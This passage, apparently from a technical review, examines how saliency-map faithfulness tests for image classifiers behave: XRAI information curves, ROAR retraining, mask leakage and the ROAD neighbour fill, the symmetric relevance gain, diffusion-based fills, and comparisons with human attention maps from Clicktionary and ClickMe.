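In a photograph of two goldfinches, the first 3% of the area that XRAI selected covered one bird and the first 10% covered both. Large positive and negative values within a segment cancel when summed, as in the patch of the four-pixel example, so a region of strong but opposing pixels ranks lower.

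The theoretical basis is weaker than the two-pixel examples suggest. Integrated Gradients guarantees that the values over the whole picture add up to the change in the output, but it doesn't guarantee this for a single region, which fits the proof by Ancona and colleagues mentioned earlier. Summing over a region averages out much of the instability, but the sum is still an estimate.

### Two information curves

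Kapishnikov and colleagues also objected to plotting the score against the number of changed pixels, as insertion and deletion curves usually do. In their view, this penalises connected regions heavily. A grainy heatmap can spread very few pixels across most of the picture. Pixels on edges also carry more information than pixels in smooth areas. For example, a line drawing of a cat is easier to recognise than a patch of its fur with the same number of pixels.

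Their test starts from a blurred picture and sharpens it in the order the heatmap gives. At each step they compress the picture and divide its file size by that of the compressed original to estimate how much information the picture contains. The accuracy information curve plots the network's accuracy against this ratio. The softmax information curve plots the probability of the original category against the same ratio, as a proportion of its value for the intact picture, which largely removes the effect of differences in starting confidence. The table gives the areas under the curves for two networks on ImageNet, and larger areas are better.

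| Heatmap | ResNet-50, softmax | ResNet-50, accuracy | Inception, softmax | Inception, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| Integrated Gradients, black and white start | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Integrated Gradients, black start | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Gradient times input | 0.315 | 0.392 | 0.298 | 0.409 |
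| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Random order | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |

XRAI did far better than the pixel method it is built on, but Grad-CAM was slightly ahead of XRAI on one of the four measures and within 0.003 of it on two others. The main difference in the table is therefore between coarse heatmaps and fine ones.

The lower half of the table is harder to reconcile with the idea that the curves measure faithfulness. On ResNet-50, an edge detector, which uses only the picture and not the network, beat Integrated Gradients with a black start on accuracy (0.552 against 0.527), while gradient times input, which does use the network, fell well below a random order. Restoring sharp edges to a blurred picture makes it easier to classify, whatever the network used in the original, so a heatmap can score well on this test by finding outlines.

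Measuring compressed size is also biased against heatmaps that highlight scattered points, whereas counting pixels penalizes connected regions. Sharp pixels scattered over a blurred background compress badly, so a grainy heatmap reaches the information limit quickly. Kapishnikov and colleagues justify their choice partly by noting that people find cluttered pictures harder to take in. This is a good reason to prefer less cluttered heatmaps when people have to read them, but it concerns plausibility rather than what the network used.

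They also support the curves by showing that the resulting rankings agree with visual impressions and with tests of how well a heatmap locates the object. This support is partly circular if the aim is to learn whether a heatmap describes the network, because a test biased towards whole objects, as human judgement is, would show the same agreement.

### What a region can hide

Deleting regions instead of single pixels makes a deletion test steadier but less sensitive to detail. Suppose a network's answer depends on one pixel inside a 9 by 9 window. One heatmap puts all its weight on that pixel, and another spreads the same total evenly over all 81. If the test ranks windows by their totals, it deletes the same window for both heatmaps and gives them the same score, although only the first singles out the pixel that matters. Vandersmissen and Oramas observe that evaluating a sparse heatmap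 by region is much like blurring it first.

This matters most for networks whose mismatch with human perception is greatest. Carter and colleagues found that a few dozen scattered pixels could be enough for a confident answer. If a network relies on such pixels in the intact picture, region deletion will remove them together with their neighbours and attribute their effect to the whole region. The resulting heatmap would look sensible but hide the network's reliance on scattered pixels. Deleting single pixels could in principle reveal this reliance, but it also causes the high-frequency damage that the borrowed heatmaps revealed.

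Segments add a further assumption, because their boundaries come from the image rather than the network. Kapishnikov and colleagues write that XRAI has no explicit rule for choosing segments that match human perception. Still, grouping pixels by colour and cutting along edges tends to produce shapes that people recognise. XRAI builds every heatmap from such segments, so even an untrained network's heatmap would have tidy outlines. If a heatmap shows a sharply outlined bird, the attribution inside the outline was high, but the sharpness comes from the segmentation. Square windows avoid this bias but introduce a cruder one, because their grid can cut through parts such as eyes and wheels.

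These biases become more serious when researchers optimise heatmaps for the tests, as in *Learn to Rank* and in the choice of filter by Muzellec and colleagues. Blurring alone greatly improved the insertion scores of two existing methods and made their deletion scores only slightly worse, so a training procedure that combines the two scores could raise its result by producing smoother heatmaps. A procedure that used only single-pixel deletion might learn patterns of dots that confuse a network on almost any photograph. Grabska-Barwińska's control would detect this second problem, because if the heatmap learned for one photograph does nearly as much damage when applied to another, most of its score is unrelated to the photograph it is meant to explain.

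## Tests that retrain the network or fill the gaps realistically

A borrowed heatmap measures how much harm deletion does to any image, but it does not prevent the harm. Researchers have tried to prevent it either by training the network on damaged images, so that holes no longer disrupt its predictions, or by filling the holes so that the image hardly looks damaged. If either approach works, a fall in the score is due almost entirely to missing evidence. Deletion would then be a better measure of what a network uses, but it might not be a better measure of what people find relevant.

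### Training a new network on damaged images

The best-known retraining test is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. It has five steps.

1. Train a network on intact images, then compute a heatmap for every training image and every test image.
2. In each image, replace the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest with the mean colour. Make separate copies of the whole collection with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.
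3. For each copy, train a new network of the same design from scratch.
4. Measure the new network's accuracy on test images with the same kind of damage.
5. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

The lower the accuracy, the better the heatmap, because the missing pixels must have held information that the new network could not find elsewhere. The new network was trained on images with grey holes, so the holes alone should not lower its accuracy.

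A ResNet-50 network classified 76.7% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such pictures reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the first network had not been trained on altered pictures, and only a small part because information was lost.

They then tested 18 ways of making heatmaps on ImageNet and on two smaller collections, Food-101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). The table gives the new networks' accuracy with the top-ranked 90% of pixels deleted. Squared SmoothGrad averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of an image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

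| Order of deletion | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deletion | 76.7% | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% |

The gradient and Integrated Gradients did worse than a random order on all three collections, and worse than an edge detector that ignores the network. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did far better than all the other methods. In the examples that Hooker and colleagues show, these two methods delete whole objects, while the others spread their deletions across the picture. Hooker and colleagues did not design ROAR to favour heatmaps that match human expectations, but the two methods that did best appear to produce such heatmaps. They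 left the reason to future research.

### The new network is not the one being explained

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the heatmap. They argue that a drop in accuracy is still meaningful, because it makes it very likely that the deleted pixels were informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not drop, the deleted pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may hold the same information.

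Suppose pixels a and b always have the same value and the original network uses only pixel a. A correct heatmap ranks pixel a first. Deleting pixel a removes everything the original network used, but a new network learns to use pixel b instead, so its accuracy doesn't change and the correct heatmap looks worthless. ROAR shows a drop in accuracy only once both pixels are deleted, which is one reason to test several amounts of deletion.

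Hooker and colleagues devised an artificial example to support retraining, but it also illustrates the objection. They generated data with 16 inputs, of which four carried information about the label, and deleted the other twelve first. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve were gone. Without retraining, it fell quickly, and they concluded that the older kind of test had made a terrible ranking look good.

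However, their formula also adds strong noise that all 16 inputs share. A model can cancel this noise by subtracting an input that contains only noise from one that contains both noise and signal. The original model therefore almost certainly gave weight to the twelve inputs that contain only noise, and losing them did harm it. A new model can work without them because it can cancel the noise using the four informative inputs alone. The result without retraining is thus correct about what the original model needed, even though retraining correctly shows that the information lies in the other four inputs.

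How much this matters for images depends on how far separately trained networks differ. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared heatmaps from pairs of separately trained networks with the same design. For almost all methods, the single-pixel heatmaps had little in common, but averaging within segments of similar pixels made them considerably more alike. Part of the difference may be pixel-level noise that gradients produce in any network, so it does not prove that the networks used different evidence. But Carter and colleagues had found that a second ResNet18 could classify only about a quarter of the pixel subsets that sufficed for the first, which also suggests that separately trained networks use different evidence.

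ROAR is therefore best understood as a measure of how much information about the category remains in a collection after deletion. This is useful for studying which parts of photographs are informative, but ROAR can reject a heatmap that correctly describes the network being checked. It also takes a lot of computation, since testing 18 methods at five levels with five runs each requires training 450 networks per collection.

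### Holes that give away the answer

One of Hooker and colleagues' results is hard to explain by redundancy alone. On Birdsnap, they combined Integrated Gradients with ordinary SmoothGrad and deleted the half of the pixels that the combined method ranked highest. New networks trained on the altered images scored 66.65%, the same as with intact images, while deleting a random half of the pixels reduced the score to 51.1%. The heatmap could have ranked useless pixels highest, but the new networks could also have learned from the positions of the deleted pixels.

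*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, by Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), explains this mask leakage with a task in which a network classifies pictures by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap highlights the object, so deletion leaves a grey hole in its place. A new network trained on these pictures learns that a hole on the left means "left". Its accuracy stays perfect, so ROAR gives the good heatmap the worst possible result.

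The leak can also favour a bad heatmap. Suppose a heatmap ranks pixels so that they are deleted from the top down in pictures of one category and from the bottom up in pictures of another, regardless of what the pictures show. When ROAR deletes the least relevant pixels first, high accuracy counts as success. The retrained network can identify the category from the position of the deleted pixels, so this heatmap gets a perfect score.

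Rong and colleagues describe the leak with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

Here $x'$ is the damaged image, $C$ is its category and the mask $M$ records which positions were deleted. The left side is the information about the category available to the new network. On the right, $I(C;x'\mid M)$ is the information the picture adds to the positions of the holes, which is what the test should measure. $I(C;M)$ is the information in the positions alone, and $I(C;M\mid x')$ is what the positions would add for someone who already had the damaged picture. If every hole is the same grey, the picture shows where the holes are, so this last term is zero and does not offset the leak, $I(C;M)$. In the left-or-right task with equally common answers, the sum is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough to answer correctly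 every time.

To measure the leak in practice, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the masks from CIFAR-10 pictures, without pixel values. When the masks came from Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad, the network reached nearly 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the whole pictures. This supports the suspicion that pixel positions helped the networks that Carter and colleagues trained on selected 5% subsets.

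### Filling a hole from its neighbours

To hide the positions, Rong and colleagues fill each hole with a weighted average of the eight surrounding pixels. The four that share an edge with the missing pixel count twice as much as the four at its corners:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{4} e_k + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{k=1}^{4} c_k$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the estimate for the missing pixel, the $e_k$ are the values of its four edge neighbours and the $c_k$ those of its four corner neighbours. For example, if the edge neighbours are 0.50, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.50, and the corner neighbours are 0.49, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50, each group adds up to 2 and the estimate is 2/6 + 2/12 = 0.5. When some neighbours are missing too, each missing pixel contributes one equation with its own unknown, and a computer solves all the equations together. The method, called noisy linear imputation, then adds a little random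 noise so that a network cannot recognise filled pixels by their exact averages.

The equations restore an isolated pixel well because neighbouring pixels are similar. In CIFAR-10, the correlation between pixels that share an edge is 0.89. Even when 90% of a picture's pixels are deleted at random, 92% of the deleted pixels are within two pixels of one that remains. But the centre of a deleted square 21 pixels wide is 11 pixels from the nearest remaining pixel. If the square covered an eye, the equations fill it with a smooth blend of the surrounding skin or fur, because nothing outside the square shows what the eye looked like.

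After half of the pixels were deleted using the combined Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad heatmap, new networks reached 75.0% accuracy with a constant fill but only 67.5% with noisy linear imputation, which closes the leak. Both fills keep the same original pixels, so accuracy probably fell because the new networks could no longer clearly detect where pixels had been deleted.

Rong and colleagues also tested whether deleting the most relevant pixels first ranked eight attribution methods in the same order as deleting the least relevant first. The table gives the rank correlation, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

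| Network | CIFAR-10, constant fill | CIFAR-10, neighbour fill | Food-101, constant fill | Food-101, neighbour fill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |

On the small CIFAR-10 images, the new fill also made retraining nearly unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first, up from 0.15 and 0.09. Rong and colleagues therefore recommend using the fill without retraining, in a test called ROAD ("remove and debias"). Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

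The results on the larger photographs of Food-101 are a reason not to rely on this. Retraining still made little difference to the rankings, but without retraining, the agreement between the orders fell from 0.32 to −0.03, so ROAD in its recommended form failed to reconcile them. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves lay close together on Food-101, so small differences could change the rankings. They also note that perfect agreement may be undesirable, because a method can be good at identifying irrelevant pixels without being equally good at identifying relevant ones.

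Filling removed pixels from their neighbours moves the test slightly closer to human relevance. In the earlier four-pixel classifier, 10a − 9b + 3c + 3d, setting a to zero lowered the score from 7 to −3, mostly by creating an edge that was not in the image. Filling a with the value of its neighbour b leaves the score at 7. A person would hardly notice the loss of such a pixel, since its surroundings show what was there. But interpolation erases fine patterns that people cannot see. If a network uses those patterns, its score will fall, and a faithful heatmap that marks them will still get credit.

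### A random block beats random dots

Both tests have a problem when the network can infer the missing pixels from those around them. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, by Song, Cha and Seo (2023), compared two ways of deleting pixels from the CUB-200 bird photographs. One deleted pixels scattered at random, and the other deleted a single rectangle in a random place. Neither used information about the network or the picture. The table shows the accuracy after retraining.

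| Share deleted | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

In ROAR, the rectangle counts as a far better heatmap. This casts doubt on Hooker and colleagues' random control, which also scattered its deletions. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad may have beaten that control by so much partly because they deleted connected areas. Their best result on Birdsnap with 90% of pixels deleted was 5.2%, almost the same as for a random rectangle on CUB-200. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but a random block would have been a much harder control to beat.

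Song and colleagues also blurred existing heatmaps before running the tests. Blurring uses neither the image nor the network, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the network to a heatmap. Yet across three collections, nine kinds of heatmap and three amounts of deletion, it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Before any blurring, heatmap smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

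An example in their proof shows how a heatmap can score better on ROAR while losing all connection with the network. An image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and its label is the value of the first pixel. A heatmap gives the value 2 to whichever pixel the model is said to rely on and 1 to the other. If each pixel is equally likely to be the one relied on, deleting the higher-ranked pixel leaves the label readable half the time. A second heatmap replaces both values with their sum, 3, and subtracts a tiny amount from the second pixel's value. This heatmap is the same whichever pixel the model relies on, but it always ranks the first pixel higher, so deletion always removes the label and the ROAR result is perfect.

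The blurring experiment is weaker evidence of a bias because, as in the tests by Vandersmissen and Oramas, blurring may also have made grainy heatmaps more accurate. The random rectangle is stronger evidence because it contained no information about the network. An earlier paper, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), had already suggested that smoothness might influence ROAR. On CIFAR-10, the paper's own method caught up with two methods that had smoother heatmaps once its heatmaps were smoothed.

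This bias offers a less encouraging explanation for ROAR's apparent agreement with people. Objects in photographs are connected areas, so a test that favours connected deletions will often favour heatmaps that cover an object. The result looks sensible to a viewer even when these heatmaps score well because large holes are hard to fill, and not because they show what the network used.

### Why the two orders of deletion contradict each other

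The choice of fill, segment size and deletion order can change which heatmap ranks first. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) tried to explain why in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They combined five fills, four segment sizes and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 set-ups, and used each to rank the same attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. The fills ranged from the mean colour to realistic image content generated by a diffusion model.

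The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings when the most relevant pixels were deleted first, and 23 when the least relevant were. One comparison of three methods filled the deleted pixels from other training photographs. Integrated Gradients ranked first when the most relevant pixels were deleted first, and last when the least relevant were. Filling the pixels with the diffusion model instead reversed those two positions. A researcher could therefore promote almost any method by choosing a suitable set-up.

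Blücher and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to how well the network copes with random deletion. They delete segments in random order, record the probability of the original category, and take the average area under the curve. They call this area the reference-out-of-model-scope score, or R-OMS:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\text{AUC}(\pi)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a random order of deletion and AUC is the area under its curve, which lies between 0 and 1. The AUC is high if the network can still recognise the category in damaged pictures and low if the damage prevents this.

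R also limits how far any heatmap can outdo a random order. If a crude fill makes the score fall so quickly that R is 0.1, even a perfect heatmap can reduce the area by at most 0.1 when the most relevant segments are deleted first, so good and bad heatmaps look alike. When the least relevant segments are deleted first, a heatmap can raise the area by as much as 0.9. With a gentler fill and an R of 0.7, these limits are 0.7 and 0.3. In their experiments, the gap between the methods' curves grew with R when the most relevant segments were deleted first (correlation 0.88) and shrank with R when the least relevant were deleted first (−0.92).

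They recommend combining both orders in a measure called the symmetric relevance gain:

$$\text{SRG} = \left(\text{AUC}_{\text{LeRF}} - R\right) + \left(R - \text{AUC}_{\text{MoRF}}\right) = \text{AUC}_{\text{LeRF}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{MoRF}}$$

The subscripts stand for least relevant first and most relevant first. If the areas are 0.55 and 0.15 and R is 0.30, the gains over a random order are 0.25 and 0.15, and the SRG is 0.40. R cancels out, so a fill that takes little compute can work as well as one that takes a lot. The 40 set-ups produced only seven rankings by this measure, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. For researchers who run only the test that deletes the most relevant pixels first, Blücher and colleagues recommend a fill with a high R, which in practice means the diffusion model.

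In their final comparison, with 25 segments per picture, Shapley values had the highest SRG, at 0.47. This method averages the effect of adding a segment over many combinations of other segments. Layer-wise relevance propagation reached 0.35, Integrated Gradients 0.23 and gradient times input 0.05, while a random heatmap scores 0. Shapley values have an advantage because they measure the effects of removing segments, as the test does. They still scored 0.40 when computed with a different fill from the one used in the test.

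Rankings can be consistent without being correct. Grabska-Barwińska found that deletion with borrowed heatmaps does unequal damage in the two orders, and subtracting the result of a random deletion order doesn't correct for this. Dividing each picture into the same segments for all methods should reduce the problem, because the test then deletes whole segments rather than single dots, even when a heatmap is grainy.

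Blücher and colleagues do not claim to bring the test closer to human relevance, and they caution against judging damaged pictures by eye. One of their two ResNet-50 networks was trained with an elaborate procedure that altered the training images in many ways. It confidently recognised photographs with large areas of plain colour, which look unnatural to people, while the standard version did not. Whether a network can handle a damaged picture therefore depends on how it was trained.

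### Training once, on random holes

That comparison suggests a compromise between leaving a network as it is and retraining it for every heatmap. Researchers could train or fine-tune one network on images with random holes and use it to test all heatmaps, instead of training hundreds. The positions of random holes are unrelated to the category, so the network cannot learn the category from them, which avoids the leak in ROAR.

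A network that has learned to cope with scattered missing pixels may still fail when a test removes one large block, so the training images would need holes of many shapes and sizes. This training also changes the network. When Carter and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with random pixels blanked out, it needed more pixels for a confident answer than before. Anyone explaining such a network should compute the heatmaps from the version trained this way, because a heatmap of the original may show evidence that the new version no longer uses. Developers who plan to explain a network can train it this way from the start, but the difficulty remains for people who want to explain someone else's finished network.

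### Generated fills and the evidence they bring

A generator avoids grey holes and new edges without changing the network, but it may restore the evidence the test was meant to remove. If the head is deleted from a photograph of a dog, the generator is likely to paint a dog's head back in. The network's score then stays high, and the head looks irrelevant. A high R-OMS cannot rule this out, because the network's score also stays high under random deletion if the generator keeps restoring what was deleted.

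The generator can also add evidence that the picture never contained. Rong and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator, to fill 30% of a picture and found new patterns on the body of a dog. When they removed most of a picture, the generator produced artefacts. They preferred their neighbour fill for this reason and because training the generator took a lot of computation. Blücher and colleagues note that a diffusion model may paint something from another category, which shifts the network's answer towards that category.

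The choice of fill can greatly affect the measured accuracy. Rong and colleagues deleted the half of the pixels that Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad ranked highest, then tested the original network. Its accuracy was 14.7% with a constant fill, 45.6% with the neighbour fill and 66.6% with the generator. Some of the increase must come from avoiding damage and some may come from restoring evidence, but these figures do not show how much comes from each.

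In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) deliberately add new evidence to the image. They test whether changing the highlighted area can turn the picture into an example of the closest competing class.

1. Find the category to which the classifier gives its second-highest score. For a picture of a cat, it might be "dog".
2. Divide the heatmap into patches and select the highest-ranked 10% to 50%. Patches are necessary because the generator does poorly with scattered single pixels.
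3. Erase the selected patches and have Stable Diffusion, a generator that follows written descriptions, fill them, using the name of the rival category as its description.
4. Run the classifier on the new picture. If its answer is anything other than the rival category, the heatmap scores zero.
5. If the answer is the rival category, compute a new heatmap for it. The score is the share of its top-ranked pixels that lie in the repainted patches or already ranked highly for the rival category in the original picture.

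Requiring the classifier to give one particular answer excludes cases in which it labels a damaged picture "jigsaw puzzle" or "fountain". It also limits which photographs can be used, since the generator must paint the rival category well enough for the classifier to recognise it. For ResNet-50, 661 categories met this condition.

Cohen and colleagues compared their test with three simpler ones by how far each separated real attribution methods from random pixel selection. They rescaled each test's results to run from 0 to 1, averaged them over the real methods, and measured the distance between that average and the random result.

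| Change to the pixels | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Mean colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Painting in the rival | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The new test separated them most clearly on the three convolutional networks, while blur did slightly better on the transformer, ViT-B/16. Clear separation is a good sign, but random selection may again be too weak a baseline. The generator can fill a connected area highlighted by a heatmap with a whole dog, but it can fit only fragments into scattered patches. Comparison with a random block would have shown how much of the difference comes from this.

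Another weakness of the scoring in step 5 is that it relies on the attribution method under test. A method that always highlights the same block in the middle of the picture, whatever the network does, would receive the full score whenever the painted dog changes the answer, because its new heatmap would lie entirely within the repainted area. The test also measures whether new evidence in an area can change a decision, not whether the old evidence there produced it. A dog painted over an empty wall might change the answer too.

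Cohen and colleagues also asked 22 people which heatmaps they preferred. They chose pictures for which their own test and a simpler one favoured different attribution methods, and showed participants the heatmaps from both methods with the picture and the network's answer. They report that participants, who gave 656 responses in total, overwhelmingly preferred the heatmap favoured by their own test. The participants also agreed with one another, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

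This is direct evidence of a closer match with human judgement, but it is evidence only of plausibility, because the participants could not know what the network had used. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless present it as showing that faithfulness and plausibility go together. On the convolutional networks, the simpler tests ranked SmoothGrad's scattered heatmaps first, while the new test favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad. Many participants therefore probably had to choose between scattered dots and a compact area on the object, and they might have chosen the compact area even if the network had relied on the dots.

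## Comparisons with pixels that people marked or experimenters planted

Participants in Cohen and colleagues' study judged heatmaps against their own idea of the right answer. Other researchers first define the right answer as a set of pixels, then measure how well each heatmap matches it. They leave the picture intact, so damage from deletion cannot distort the result. A good match shows that the heatmap is plausible if people marked the pixels, and is evidence that the heatmap is faithful if an experimenter built a task that the network can solve only by using those pixels.

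### Boxes, masks and the pointing game

The pointing game checks only whether the highest point of a heatmap lies on the object. Mask scores use more of the heatmap. A common one, intersection over union, keeps every pixel above a threshold and divides the area these pixels share with the object by the total area the two cover.

Suppose a dog covers 4,000 pixels and a network recognises it by its head, which covers 1,000. A heatmap that highlights exactly the head is accurate and scores a hit in the pointing game, but its intersection over union is 0.25, while a heatmap that covers the whole dog scores 1. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) criticise intersection over union for favouring heatmaps that cover the object's whole surface. They add that pointing at the centre of every picture does well in the pointing game.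 Petsiuk and colleagues' objection to hand-drawn boxes applies to both tests, since a network may have used the object's surroundings.

### Outlines that a classifier hardly needs

Koh, Samek and colleagues (2016) ran a deletion test on marked pixels in *Object Boundary Detection and Classification with Image-level Labels*, after trying to find the outlines of objects with a classifier trained without labelled outlines. They treated the highest values in the classifier's heatmaps as outline pixels. The best heatmaps, from LRP, reached an average precision of 31.4%, where 100% means that every outline pixel ranks above all others. A network trained on labelled outlines reached 54.6%. Koh and colleagues suspected that their classifier relied more on edges and textures inside an object than on its outer boundary.

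To check, they randomly recoloured the outline that people had labelled and recorded the classifier's score. They then did the same to an equal number of a heatmap's highest-ranked pixels, and repeated each replacement 200 times with new colours.

| Pixels replaced | Average score afterwards | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.20 | |
| Outlines labelled by people | 7.73 | 2.47 |
| Top-ranked by deconvolution | 5.68 | 4.52 |
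| Top-ranked by LRP | 1.73 | 8.47 |

The heatmaps suggest where the other evidence was. Most methods highlighted the face of a cat. LRP gave high values to the windows of a car and almost none to the edge of its roof.

The gap between 2.47 and 8.47 is large, but some of it may come from the shapes of the deleted areas. Filling an outline with random colours leaves a noisy line in its place, so the object's shape may survive the deletion. Koh and colleagues also had no equally large random set of pixels for comparison, so we cannot tell whether outline pixels matter more than average ones. Finally, they recorded raw scores after random fill, and Srinivas and Fleuret's experiments give reason to distrust that combination.

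The labels have a limitation too, because they show where an object ends, which is not necessarily what a person needs to see. People also recognise a cat by its face, so the classifier and its human users may agree more than these numbers indicate.

### A game that finds the informative parts

Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017), in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, collected human data closer to what a heatmap is supposed to show. They built Clicktionary, an online game in which one player, the teacher, sees a photograph and the other, the student, sees a blank canvas. As the teacher moves the mouse over the photograph, squares of 18 by 18 pixels appear in the same places on the canvas until the student types the object's name. Pairs that need fewer squares score better, which encourages the teacher to start with the most informative part. Averaging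 the squares over many pairs gives a human heatmap. For a pair of glasses, the frame received higher values than the lenses.

The game works like an insertion test with a person in place of the network. One person guesses what another needs to see, which avoids the half a million judgements that backward selection would require.

Linsley and colleagues collected maps for two sets of 100 ImageNet photographs in two rounds of the game, with 46 and 14 players. When they randomly split each round's players in half, the rank correlations between the two halves' maps were 0.88 and 0.79. Heatmaps for the network VGG16 matched the human maps much less closely. The correlation was 0.33 for LRP and 0.03 for a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strongly the output responds to changes at each place. For class activation mapping, a coarse method related to Grad-CAM, it was 0.10 in one round and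 0.06 in the other, even though the researchers had picked the version that best matched the human maps. They concluded that people and networks use different visual strategies.

That conclusion depends partly on the attribution method. The correlation ranged from 0.03 to 0.33 for the same network, so a low value may mean only that the heatmap describes the network badly. The rules of the game also kept the human maps compact, because each new square had to appear close to the last one. This stopped teachers from clicking all over the canvas and made it harder for students to guess the object from the shape of the revealed area, which would be a human version of mask leakage. But it also prevented teachers from marking scattered points, and a grainy heatmap will correlate poorly with a compact one even if both centre on the same part.

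People also agreed less across rounds than within them. On ten photographs that both groups of players saw, the two groups' maps correlated at only 0.55, which makes the gap between LRP's 0.33 and human agreement look smaller.

### More accurate networks agree less with people

ClickMe, a later version of the game, replaces the student with a network, VGG16. This let the researchers collect maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs, although the maps may partly reflect what helps VGG16. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared these maps with gradient heatmaps of 84 networks. It divided each network's average rank correlation with the human maps by 0.66, the correlation between maps from random halves of the players, so a score of 100% would mean that the network agreed with people as well as people agreed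 with each other.

DenseNet121 agreed with people most, at 38%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. Agreement fell among more accurate networks. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network in the comparison, classified 85.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but its agreement with people was 22%. BagNet-33 agreed with people equally well, with an accuracy of only 63%. As a control, Fel and colleagues averaged the human maps into a single map, which has its high values near the centre and is the same for every picture. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched the individual human maps better than this average did.

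Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extended the comparison to hundreds of networks, 111 of which matched human accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows several labels per picture. Agreement peaked with an adversarially trained ResNet50 and dropped steeply among more accurate networks. The ResNet50's heatmaps accounted for about 50% of the variance in the human maps. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 38%, which uses a different measure. Linsley, Feng and Serre think that the newer networks use background textures, overall image statistics and labels that appear in the picture. In one example, a vision transformer relied on watermarks.

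The use of gradient heatmaps could account for some of this decline. Fel and colleagues chose them because one procedure works for all 84 networks without tuning, but how grainy the heatmaps are varies with the network's architecture. Adversarial training makes gradients less grainy, which would bring them closer to smooth human maps regardless of what evidence the network used.

Two other results, which do not rely on gradient heatmaps, support the idea that the networks themselves have diverged from people. Fel and colleagues recruited 199 people to sort photographs into animals and non-animals after seeing each one for 400 milliseconds, with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible. They report the same trade-off between accuracy and human-like behaviour. Linsley and colleagues found in 2025 that networks also became worse at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual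 cortex as their accuracy on ImageNet rose above about 70%. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people at classification, predicted this activity no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

Fel and colleagues showed that a network can be both accurate and closer to people if its training rewards both. Their neural harmonizer adds a penalty for heatmaps that differ from human ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_i \left\| z\left(P_i(g)\right)^+ - z\left(P_i(\phi)\right)^+ \right\|_2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

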